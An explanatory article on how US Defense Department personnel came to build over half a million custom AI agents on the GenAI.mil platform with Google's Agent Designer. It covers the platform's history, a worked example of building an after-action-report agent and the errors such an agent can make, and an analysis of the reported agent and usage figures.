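# Custom AI agents on GenAI.mil: how Pentagon personnel came to build more than half a million

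## The Pentagon's AI platform before custom agents, to March 2026

In November 2026, Google Public Sector, the part of Google that sells to governments, said that US defense personnel had deployed more than half a million custom AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal platform for commercial AI. It made the claim in *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an article it sponsored on the website of the trade publication Defense One, and said that users had built over 40,000 agents in the first week.

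GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025. It is a website on the Defense Department's unclassified network where some three million service members, civilians and contractors can use AI models from private companies. For its first three months, it had no tool for ordinary users to build agents. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025 under Executive Order 14347, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

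A generative AI model is a program that has learned patterns from huge collections of text, images or code and can produce new material of the same sort. Google's Gemini, for example, can turn rough notes into a memo. The text a user types is called a prompt. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that someone asked the platform in its first days how it would help the department achieve its mission. It replied with a list that ranged from refining documents to analyzing satellite images. A program that converses this way, prompt after prompt, is called a chatbot, and ChatGPT is the most familiar example.

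An agent is an AI model that someone has set up with instructions, and often data and tools, to carry out a multi-step task. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record of Mr. Cameron Stanley*, gave Congress the example of agents on GenAI.mil that query the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, to help staff meet legislative requirements. A chatbot can also answer questions about statutes, but its user has to explain the task and direct each step.

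### Chatbots before GenAI.mil

The military had been trying out large language models for more than two years before GenAI.mil opened. In August 2023, Pentagon leaders set up Task Force Lima to study the risks and find promising uses, and in late 2024 they announced plans to wind it down. DefenseScoop, in *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, described the services' approaches during this period as fragmented. The Army managed CamoGPT, the Air Force had NIPRGPT, and some personnel used Ask Sage.

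In June 2024, the Air Force launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot for correspondence, background papers and code, named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* describes it as an "experimental bridge" to better commercial products. The Air Force released it partly because leaders feared that troops without an approved tool would paste sensitive data into unapproved ones.

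NIPRGPT does not fit well with Pentagon officials' later description of these years as a time of home-made models and few users. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, spoke in September 2026 of "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). But an Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that NIPRGPT was a set of commercial tools that industry and the laboratory had integrated together (*Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*). Its underlying models reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude (*Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The spokesperson also said that more than 700,000 people had used it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 users that officials give as the starting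 point for GenAI.mil, even if many of the 700,000 tried NIPRGPT once and left.

The department lacked a single system that everybody accepted. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could buy existing ones.

NIPRGPT is also a convenient place to learn the Pentagon's security vocabulary, because the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) applies each term to a working system:

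- **Controlled unclassified information (CUI)** is information that the government does not classify but that law or policy requires staff to protect. The technical details of NIPRGPT's own defenses are an example. They are not secret, yet staff may not share them on social media or with the press.
- **Impact Level 5 (IL5)** is a step on the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of data that a cloud system may hold. It covers sensitive unclassified data; classified data starts at Impact Level 6. NIPRGPT had an IL5 rating, so an airman could put CUI into it but nothing classified.
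- An **Authorization to Operate (ATO)** is an official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run on a government network. NIPRGPT had one, which rested on evidence that it met federal security controls, and the Air Force told users that they could therefore use the tool for real work.

Despite these approvals, the Air Force barred personal data, health records and export-controlled data from NIPRGPT. It warned that the model could produce false answers, known as hallucinations, and left users to check them. An IL5 approval concerns data protection and is not evidence that the answers are right.

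### The 2025 contracts and the office in charge

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs GenAI.mil. In July 2025, five months before the platform launched, the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI, each allowing the department to spend up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which agents carry out some of the steps, for a variety of military missions. The office called its approach "commercial-first". At the time, it was still giving the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, access to general-purpose models through an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage.

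Three of the four companies eventually had models on GenAI.mil. Google's were there from the first day, and the department announced on August 31, 2026, that it was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Anthropic stayed out after a dispute over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*.

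The CDAO's chief had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. On August 14, 2025, a month after the contracts, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the office under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who also acts as the department's chief technology officer. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, as saying that the message to the force was that AI was not a priority. Supporters argued that the move would bring research and deployment closer together. Shanahan's worry proved misplaced for GenAI.mil, at least. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit inside Michael's organization, had the platform running within four months, and the secretary of defense promoted it in person.

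### The launch in December 2025

The first product on the platform was Gemini for Government, Google's AI product for US agencies. Google Cloud (2025) said it could be used to summarize policy handbooks, generate compliance checklists, and pull key terms out of statements of work. It also said that it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), all tools on the site were certified for CUI and IL5. Users needed a common access card (the military's standard identity card) and a connection to the unclassified network.

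Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel in a memo to log in to GenAI.mil, learn the platform and build it into their daily work at once (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He wrote that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day". Posters around the Pentagon showed him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam, over the words "I want YOU to use AI".

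The same words appeared in a pop-up window on work computers. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues had wondered whether an adversary had hacked their machines; according to Lopez, others suspected a cybersecurity test. Hegseth's messages confirmed that the pop-up was genuine. The department had promised free training for all employees, and an online training page existed, but a week later DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for.

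People who did use it mostly gave it paperwork. Hegseth had talked in a launch video about rapidly analyzing video and imagery, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025), but the uses DefenseScoop heard about were award packages, emails, memorandums and performance reviews. An infantry corporal wrote whole standard operating procedures with it and found it covered points he had not considered, though he warned that everything needed proofreading. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable drafts that lacked military doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler.

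People disagreed just as much about the product itself. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had given its staff, if not the best. A defense official said that people were "furious" because the new platform could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to switch off. DefenseScoop granted most of these people anonymity, and it interviewed too few of them to show which view was more common.

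The defense official criticized the platform's use of retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the model looks up material in a set of documents before it answers. Earlier military tools drew on collections that their users had chosen and checked. The official said that Gemini for Government drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and that the average user would not know that a setting could turn this off. The official called the result "catastrophic for accuracy", while the department had advertised the connection to Google Search as making hallucinations much less likely. Neither offered test results. Web sources can help with general questions, but the official had a point about work that depends on verified military documents, where users need to know which pages the model has read.

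Emilia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official, argued that some staff had probably already been using AI on their home computers and that GenAI.mil gave them a safer place to experiment, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

### The January strategy and adoption by the services

Hegseth signed the department's AI strategy on January 9, 2026, and the department released it three days later as the AI Acceleration Strategy. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three projects concern combat, two concern intelligence, and two cover the department's everyday business. One of the last two is GenAI.mil, which aims to give all three million personnel access to leading AI models at every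 classification level. The other, Enterprise Agents, is supposed to work out how to develop and deploy office agents quickly and securely. A separate combat project, Agent Network, deals with agents for battle management.

In the memo, Hegseth prioritized speed. He told the CDAO to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. He listed Authorizations to Operate, along with testing and contracting rules, among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also told the CDAO to measure how much staff used AI systems and how the systems affected missions. These measures became the main basis for future funding, so a high count of users or agents could help a project keep its money.

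In a speech at SpaceX's Texas site the same month, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the new head of the CDAO. He called slow approvals "operational risks", Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The armed services moved to GenAI.mil within weeks. The Air Force had already shut down NIPRGPT on December 31, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool, and the memo announcing the closure acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need. The Marine Corps followed on January 21 with an order, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), that moved all duplicate general-purpose use of generative AI onto the new platform. Marines could enter CUI but no personal, health or classified information,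 and each user was accountable for anything made with the system's help. Captain Christopher Clark, the Corps' AI lead, told DefenseScoop that Marines had never before had a service-wide tool of this kind (*Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*).

By February 2 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force had made the same choice, and a Pentagon official counted 1.1 million unique users, as DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. That figure does not separate one-time users from daily users. The Navy made the platform mandatory, while the Army let its people keep their older models. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, kept developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

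At this stage GenAI.mil was mainly a chatbot. The Marine Corps order listed a chat window, file uploads, answers drawn from the user's own documents, web search, a "deep research" function and saved conversations. It listed tools for developing agents only as a future capability, with no date. Seven weeks later, on March 10, 2026, Google introduced Agent Designer on the platform (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*).

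## March 2026: what Agent Designer is and how an agent is built with it

The Pentagon and Google announced Agent Designer on the same day but described different uses for it. In a post on X, *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Pentagon's technology office told all personnel that they could now create "custom AI assistants" without coding experience. The office said these agents could perform multi-step tasks, take in data from various sources and be shared with a whole team for immediate use. It said operators could generate after-action reports automatically, analysts could turn images containing CUI into memos, and comptrollers, who manage budgets, could build apps to analyze financial data.

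Kelly, the Google vice president who announced the tool for the company, described more routine office work. An agent could draft an award submission, a list of action items from a team call, or a read-ahead, the short paper people get before a meeting. It could also break a large project into a checklist with dates.

Both announcements covered only unclassified work. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the platform, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department was starting there because most of the users were there. Classified and top secret networks would come later. Unclassified work includes CUI, so a unit can give an agent internal notes that it could not publish. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’*, the Pentagon did not say whether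 Agent Designer would also work with the OpenAI and xAI models the department planned to add.

The platform came with pre-built agents, so users could try one without building it. The Pentagon said there were "several". Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, citing Bloomberg, reported eight but listed only three of their tasks: summarizing meeting notes, building budgets, and checking proposed actions against the national defense strategy. Neither the Pentagon's announcement nor Google's included the full list.

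### Building an agent

In an after-action report, a unit compares what it planned with what happened and records what to do differently. Suppose a transport company has just finished a night convoy exercise. Its operations sergeant has notes from four sources and wants an agent that can turn such notes into a first draft of the report after every exercise. The steps for building it come from Google's instructions for Gemini Enterprise, its commercial product. Google Cloud calls the Gemini Enterprise app a "critical feature" of Gemini for Government.

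The sergeant can describe the agent in a chat box and let Gemini produce a first version, or open the "flow builder" and fill in the settings by hand. The chat box is quicker, and the sergeant can switch between the two. In August 2026, Mike Olness, a program manager at the Defense Standardization Program Office, presented Pentagon staff with the same choice between a guided question-and-answer session and building the agent themselves (Olness, 2026, *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*).

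The first description matters because Gemini has little other information to work from. Google Cloud recommends naming the task, the data to use, the tone, the length and anything to leave out, rather than writing a request like "Create an agent for sales emails." Users can also tell Gemini to ask them questions before it builds anything. The sergeant might request an agent that drafts after-action reports from exercise notes, and tell Gemini to ask first which headings the company uses.

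Gemini then generates the agent, and the sergeant can open its settings to see and change the result. They include a name, a short description and the instructions, which tell the model what to do each time someone uses the agent. After some editing, the instructions might read:

> Draft an after-action report from the notes the user supplies. Follow the headings in the attached template. Use only facts from the notes, and name the note that each fact comes from. Where the notes conflict or leave a gap, write CHECK and explain the problem. Do not guess. Stay under two pages.

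The next setting is the model. Google Cloud recommends its Flash models for quick lookups and everyday conversation, and its larger Pro models for complex reasoning or combining several documents. The sergeant's agent has to reconcile four sets of notes, so Pro is the better choice.

Under "Knowledge", the sergeant attaches the company's report template. Files attached here stay with the agent, so nobody has to upload the template again. The notes differ from one exercise to the next, so the user supplies them in the chat. Google suggests having an administrator put large reference libraries and documents of more than 100 pages in a connected data store, a searchable collection where the agent looks up the relevant parts.

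An agent can also use data outside its own files through connectors to other systems. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* covers two kinds. A federated connector sends a query to the other system, such as Google Drive or Microsoft 365, and returns the results without keeping a copy in Gemini's index. An ingestion connector copies the data into Google's cloud in advance and indexes it there. With a connector to the company's shared folder, the sergeant would not need to upload the notes.

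A single agent is enough for the sergeant's few pages of notes. For a bigger job, the builder can add sub-agents, each with its own instructions for one part of the work, and the main agent coordinates them. One sub-agent could put the events of the exercise in order, a second could compare them with the plan, and the main agent could write the report. Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* calls an agent with sub-agents "multi-step" and one without them "single-step". Google advises beginners to start with a basic agent and expand it once it works.

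Before launching the agent, the sergeant can try it in a preview tab, ideally with notes from an old exercise that already has a good report. If the draft leaves out the maintenance problems, the sergeant can use the chat box to ask for a change or rewrite the instructions directly. The sergeant then clicks "Create" to launch the agent.

In the commercial product, the owner shares a finished agent by entering colleagues' email addresses or copying a link. According to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, the owner can share it with anyone in the organization, up to 1,500 individual accounts, unless an administrator has chosen to review such requests. People who use a shared agent can question it about the files under "Knowledge" even if they aren't allowed to open them. If the sergeant attached last year's full reports as models of good style, everyone with access to the agent could ask it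 what went wrong last year. Data that comes through a connector is safer in this respect because each user's own permissions still apply.

The last setting is the schedule. An agent can run a prompt its owner has saved hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly. Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions* explains that these runs use the owner's login credentials, which expire every 14 days. The owner has to refresh the credentials by hand or the runs will fail. A schedule would be of little use to the sergeant, who has no notes to report on until the next exercise.

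### Which of these functions GenAI.mil has

Google's compliance list is a poor guide to what Pentagon staff can use. As of September 24, 2026, six months after Agent Designer appeared on GenAI.mil, Google Cloud still listed it as under review by the Defense Information Systems Agency at Impact Level 4. The best public evidence of what staff can use comes from people who have used the platform.

The most detailed account is DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, by Silas Schaeffer, a contract learning specialist at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency who tested the agent tool in spring 2026. He was generally favorable to the platform, which makes his list of missing functions more credible. But he was one user writing in May, and the department has kept adding features since.

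| Function | Gemini Enterprise, the commercial product | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Building by description or by hand | Yes | Yes; Olness showed both in August 2026 |
| Instructions, attached files and suggested prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of Gemini model | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agents | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled runs | Yes | Yes; Schaeffer had a brief generated every morning |
| Sharing | By email address or link | Person by person, with no link as of May 2026 |
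| Email and shared folders | Yes, through connectors | Not as of May 2026; Google listed Impact Level 5 approval of these connectors as pending in September |
| Pentagon databases | Not applicable | Olness described it as possible in August 2026, partly as a vision |
| Pausing a scheduled run for the user's approval | Yes | No public confirmation |

The entry on Pentagon databases deserves some caution. Olness told his audience that users could connect custom agents directly to the War Data Platform, the department's system for data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. He said an agent could query only the data its user already had permission to see. If so, the department had removed one of the limits Schaeffer met in May, when agents could draw only on public sources and uploaded files. But Olness called his main example a "visionary" use, and he didn't describe any agent that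 someone had built and run this way. He had also made the slides with AI, and a backup slide shows the prompt. The claim may still be right, but a user's report of a working agent would be better evidence.

Google has also kept developing the commercial tool. Google Cloud later advertised steps that apply an organization's rules the same way every time, and points where a person must review the agent's work. In spring 2026, Google said the version in Gemini for Government could build agents that start when an event occurs (a trigger) instead of at a set time. There is no public account of anyone using triggers on GenAI.mil.

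### What happens when the agent runs

Back at the transport company, the sergeant opens the finished agent and supplies these notes:

- Convoy commander: "Plan was 12 trucks, leave 2000, arrive 2300. Left 2040, had to wait for the fuel truck."
- Radio operator: "No contact with rear of convoy 2120 to 2150."
- Mechanic: "Truck 7 stopped 2130, coolant leak. Recovery team got to it 2215."
- Gate log: "11 trucks in by 2350."

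The notes contain no names because the ban on personal data covers what users put into GenAI.mil. An instruction to keep names out of the report would not be enough, so the sergeant has to remove them before entering the notes.

The software now combines the agent's instructions, the template, the notes and the sergeant's request into one long text for the model. This text has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once. In the commercial product, attached files can take up to 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Google Cloud says the software reloads them on every turn of the conversation. The software has to supply the company's template each time because the model does not permanently learn it.

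Next, the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the agent had access to a maintenance database, for instance, the model might request the repair history of Truck 7. The software would carry out the search and add the results to the text, and the model would then continue, perhaps with another search. Planning, in an agent of this kind, mostly means choosing the next step in light of the goal and the results so far. The sergeant's agent has no tools. It has everything it needs from the start, and it goes straight to the draft:

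> The convoy left 40 minutes late because it waited for the fuel truck (convoy commander). All drivers received a safety briefing before departure. Truck 7 stopped at 2130 with a coolant leak (mechanic). The recovery team needed 45 minutes to reach it because a radio failure kept the crew from calling for help (radio operator, mechanic). Eleven of 12 trucks arrived by 2350, 50 minutes behind schedule (gate log). The recommendations are to fuel the trucks earlier in the day and to rehearse a backup for lost radio contact.

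This would save the sergeant some typing. It also contains two errors, of types that are common in text from AI models.

The first is the safety briefing, which none of the notes mentions. Reports of this sort often include one, so a model trained on many of them can easily add it. The instructions were to write CHECK where there was a gap, but instructions only make errors like this less likely. Here a reviewer can spot the error because the sentence cites no source. But a model can also attach a real source to an invented fact, so the reviewer has to read the notes.

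The second error is harder to catch because the times in the sentence are all correct and both sources are real. The radio operator lost contact with the rear of the convoy from 2120 to 2150, and Truck 7 broke down during that half hour. The model treated this overlap as cause and effect. Nobody wrote that the crew had tried to call for help, or even that Truck 7 was at the rear. The recovery team also took another 25 minutes to arrive after contact returned at 2150. Perhaps it was parked too far away. If so, the error will lead the company to rehearse its radio procedures instead of moving its recovery vehicle.

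Olness considered false connections like this more dangerous than invented text. In his example, an AI model attributes a part's failures to a military standard when the real cause is a supply chain problem. He recommended that users check the cited sources, search the original documents for context the model left out, and have colleagues review any analysis before acting on it. For an after-action report, the most useful check is probably to ask the people who were there, because the agent has only their notes.

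Even if the sergeant corrects both errors in the chat, the next report may well contain the same kind of mistake. When Schaeffer wrote about the platform for DefenseScoop, it had no memory between chats, so a correction in one had no effect on later ones. To make the correction last, the sergeant would have to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "Do not state a cause unless a note states it."

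Schaeffer also found it hard to get the report out of the chat. The platform's document generator failed regularly, had trouble with tables and fonts, and could not produce spreadsheets. Very large requests hit a limit, and the user then had to prompt the agent to continue. He attributed this to the context window, but a cap on the length of a single reply may also have contributed, since the agent could continue when prompted.

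### Saved prompts and agents that act

The sergeant could have got the same draft without Agent Designer by pasting the instructions, the template and the notes into an ordinary Gemini chat, because the model would receive much the same text. The custom agent spares people the pasting and gives everyone in the company the same instructions. It is a saved prompt with a file attached, much like the custom GPTs that ChatGPT users have long been able to make.

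That can still be useful. At a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in July 2026, instructors showed airmen how to build an agent around a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. They called such agents narrow, task-specific assistants. Highland wrote in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* that a supervisor with a question about uniforms may read through a long instruction and still reach a different answer from the squadron next door. If both squadrons use the same agent, they are more likely to get the same answer, but they will also share any mistake it makes.

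An agent can also run on a schedule, without anyone typing a request. Schaeffer built one that used public sources to write a new brief on personnel recovery news every morning. He had to go to GenAI.mil to read it, because the agent could not email it to his team or even to him. In his view, limits like this kept it from being a true agent, and he described Agent Designer as "largely" a "customizable chatbot builder".

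Agents can do more in the commercial product, where Google lists Gmail, Google Drive and Jira, a task-tracking program, among the tools that builders can connect. A scheduled run can stop before an action and wait for the user to click "Approve". A version of the sergeant's agent with the right connectors could collect the notes from a shared folder, draft the report, email it to the company commander and open a repair request for Truck 7. It would then be changing things outside the chat, and an error could spread before anyone had read the draft. The failures that skeptics cite, such as an Amazon agent that deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage, involved agents that could make changes outside a chat.

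Press descriptions of the Pentagon's agents fit the commercial product better than the one on GenAI.mil. Bloomberg wrote that they could "undertake work independently" for a user who sets them tasks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) called them "semi-autonomous" and said they can act on a user's instructions, for example by replying to emails, updating software, or compiling sources and drafting a report. Of these, only compiling sources and drafting a report matches what Schaeffer could do a month later. "Semi-autonomous" fairly describes his morning brief but is too strong for the sergeant's agent, which does nothing until someone opens it and supplies notes. Still, many people wanted that kind of drafting. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that after-action reports were among the most popular uses, and the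 outlet stressed that a person should review each draft before submitting it.

"Vibe-coding" is a mostly disparaging term for making software by telling an AI model what you want and letting it write the code. Breaking Defense applied it to Agent Designer because the user describes a goal and the tool does the rest. The comparison fits in that a user can accept whatever Gemini generates and click "Create" without testing it. But Gemini mainly generates instructions in ordinary English here, along with settings for the model, the files and the data. Someone who cannot program has little chance of finding a fault in a thousand lines of generated code, whereas the sergeant can read the agent's instructions in a minute and see that they contain no rule about causes.

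## March and April 2026: the first 100,000 agents and how much they were used

On March 18, eight days after the launch, Cameron Stanley told a conference of government contractors that Pentagon employees had created about 8,000 agents within 48 hours and 20,000 after two weeks, according to GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). The article calls the tool "Agent Builder" and dates it to the beginning of March. Either Stanley was speaking imprecisely or some staff had the tool before Google announced it on March 10.

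Google later gave a more dramatic account in a sponsored article on the Defense One website, saying that Stanley had anticipated "a handful of agents" and that users built over 40,000 in the first week. GovConWire quotes no such forecast from him, but it does quote his surprise that people with "very little coding experience" were finding uses for the tool "in ways that just are blowing our minds".

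The two counts are hard to reconcile. On Stanley's figures, staff built 4,000 agents a day for two days and then about 2,000 a day, as one might expect after a launch rush. To pass Google's figure of 40,000 within the week, they would have had to speed up to about 6,400 a day, over a weekend. That could happen if word was spreading, and both figures could be right if Stanley's 20,000 was already a few days old when he used it. Google may also have counted drafts that Stanley left out. Google runs the software and should be able to count them accurately, but Stanley's number is safer for the first week because he gave it at the time, while Google's appeared eight months later in marketing material.

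The total for mid-April is better supported. An unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that users had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, which matches the launch date. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that on April 23 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering directorate, also spoke of 100,000 agents but said "two weeks later", although the launch was more than six weeks earlier. He had just mentioned that the CDAO was releasing agents, so he may have been counting from a later release, or he may have misspoken.

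| Date in 2026, counting from the launch on March 10 | Agents built | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | About 8,000 | Stanley, on March 18 |
| March 17 | Over 40,000 | Google, in November |
| March 18 | 20,000 | Stanley, on March 18 |
| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | An unnamed official |
| April 23 | 100,000 | Glassman |

If Google's first-week figure is right, users built another 63,000 agents in the next four weeks, or about 16,000 a week, less than half the first week's pace. If Stanley's is right, they built 83,000 in slightly less than four weeks, or more than 21,000 a week, and the pace did not drop. TechRadar's *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* put the rate at over 20,000 a week, but that is an average for the whole period and would be the same with either figure.

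### How much people used them

The official also told Breaking Defense that users had run more than 1.1 million sessions in total and were averaging about 180,000 a week at the time. A session is one use of one agent by one user.

The total works out to about 11 sessions per agent since the launch, and the weekly rate to 1.7 per agent. These are low averages for software meant to take over routine work, but many of the agents were only days old, and some tasks do not come up often. The transport company's after-action agent, for example, could work as intended and still run only once or twice after each exercise.

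The two figures also suggest that use had passed its peak. The 1.1 million sessions average 220,000 a week over five weeks, and the true average was higher because the tool had been available for slightly less than five weeks. The rate in mid-April was 180,000 a week. If that was the rate in the latest week, the earlier weeks averaged about 230,000, so use had fallen by roughly a fifth while the number of agents kept growing. TechRadar wrote that usage was "climbing just as quickly" as the number of agents, but the official's figures don't support that.

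Early trials are the most likely reason for a drop. When a new tool arrives, people open a few agents to see what they do, and many don't come back. Builders also test their own agents. If each new agent got three test runs and the Pentagon counted every run as a session, 16,000 to 21,000 new agents a week would produce 48,000 to 63,000 test sessions, or about a quarter to a third of the weekly total. The official did not say whether test runs count as sessions.

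Use may not have dropped, however. At 180,000 sessions a week, reaching 1.1 million takes just over six weeks. If some staff had the tool from the beginning of March, as GovConWire reported, then six weeks is about right and use could have been level throughout. The official's timeline of less than five weeks suggests a decline, but I would not put much weight on its size.

Averages also don't show how unevenly people used the agents. Breaking Defense explained that a popular agent might have thousands of sessions a week with thousands of different users, while one person might use a niche agent once. If 50 popular agents had 2,000 sessions each, they would account for 100,000 of the week's 180,000 sessions, leaving 80,000 for the other 103,000 or so agents. At least 23,000 agents would then have gone unused that week, and probably far more, which would mean a few shared tools and a great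 many abandoned experiments. But the total would be the same if nearly every agent had a single owner who opened it once or twice a week, which would mean that using agents was a habit across the workforce. The official did not say how many agents had any use in the past month or how many had a user other than their builder, and both numbers would be needed to tell which case was closer to the truth.

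Glassman said the platform had more than 1.2 million users, so the 180,000 sessions in a week could have involved at most 15 percent of them, and fewer than 9 percent could have built an agent. Both shares were probably smaller, since people who like a tool of this kind tend to make several agents and use them repeatedly. If the official's session count included the agents that came with the platform, people used the custom ones even less than these averages suggest.

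### What the agents did

Besides after-action reports, the official named staff estimates among the most popular jobs for agents. A staff estimate is a formal assessment of what a unit would need to carry out an operation. A logistics officer's estimate, for example, might cover the fuel and trucks a plan requires and whether the unit has them. These estimates follow a set format, so an agent with a template is well suited to drafting them. But a template doesn't ensure that the assessment is right, and people are more inclined to trust a wrong fuel figure when the estimate is well formatted.

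Breaking Defense also listed agents that describe images in written reports and agents that analyze financial data or strategy documents. TechRadar counted all of these among the most widely used, but Breaking Defense had said only that they were available. Breaking Defense took the image example from the Department of War's launch announcement, which shows how the department hoped people would use the tool and isn't evidence of actual use.

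Stanley's examples in March included writing memos and reviewing emails. In a more ambitious case, he said, one office was combining four sources of CUI to get a better dashboard. He did not explain how the data reached the agent. Given the limits Schaeffer met in May, someone may have been uploading four files by hand. Manual uploads can still be worthwhile, but the dashboard would be only as current as the last one.

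In his statement to Congress in May, Stanley said agents were also giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", the rules on whom and what forces may attack and how they must treat prisoners and civilians. This is the most serious use any official has described. He presented these agents as replacements for "static manuals". An agent can find the relevant passage faster than a person can, but applying it to a particular case takes legal judgment, and a wrong answer about prisoners does more harm than one about uniforms. Stanley did not say who had built the agents, who used them, or whether military lawyers had checked their answers.

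The best-documented agents from these weeks belong to an Army contracting office. The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put three agents into use across the brigade on April 8, four weeks after the launch, according to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026), an article on the military's news service. All three deal with the paperwork that comes before a contract:

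- One helps with market research reports, which set out what suppliers can offer before the Army decides how to buy it.
- Another drafts performance work statements, which tell a contractor what results the Army expects.
- The last reviews performance work statements, including for compliance with the rules.

At Fort Hood the agents support III Armored Corps and its subordinate units. Both the brigade's contract specialists and the units that need the goods or services can use them. This is sensible, because a unit that rarely buys anything is likely to submit a weak first draft, which the specialists then have to send back. The brigade said the agents made the documents better and faster to produce, but it published no measurements. If the reviewing agent runs on the same Gemini model as the drafting agent, it may overlook the same mistakes, so a clean review should not replace a specialist's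 reading.

The brigade can pass the agents' instructions to other offices in the Army Contracting Command, which can adapt them to their own templates. The 905th Contracting Battalion was doing something similar. Such copying is a good way to spread useful agents, and it also raises the count. If ten offices each set up their own version of the three agents, the platform would presumably record 30 agents. Individuals also had a reason to make copies, because they could not yet share an agent by link.

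Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) describes two other examples that the Pentagon supplied in April, one concerning a personnel database at Navy Recruiting Command and the other statements of work at a Defense Logistics Agency laboratory. These are weaker evidence because the article says that staff used generative AI but not that they built agents. The staff may have done the work in an ordinary chat.

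Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force reserve officer, said in mid-2026 that the uses he saw were generally low-risk and administrative, with people reviewing the results. His comments appeared in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article that promotes Google's work on the platform. Google sells the tool and so has reason to call it safe, but his description fits nearly every use officials had named by then. The exception was the law of armed conflict.

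According to the same article, military staff often change jobs every two or three years. An agent built around one officer's preferences may not help the next officer much, and that officer might build another without deleting the old one. Five weeks was too short for this turnover to matter much, but it would gradually fill the platform with agents that nobody needs.

### Why people built so many

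Building an agent took little effort. Before Agent Designer, a clerk who wanted a small program for a recurring report usually had to find a programmer, whose time was hard to justify if only a few people read the report. With Agent Designer, the clerk could try the idea in an afternoon and drop it if it failed. This ease explains both the large number of agents and the small number of sessions per agent, because people will build things they are not sure they need when it takes little effort.

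Staff also had more work and fewer colleagues. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through the Deferred Resignation Program, which gave federal civilians a period of paid leave if they agreed to resign. He expected staffing pressure to continue. When one short-handed team had a report due to Congress, he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could.

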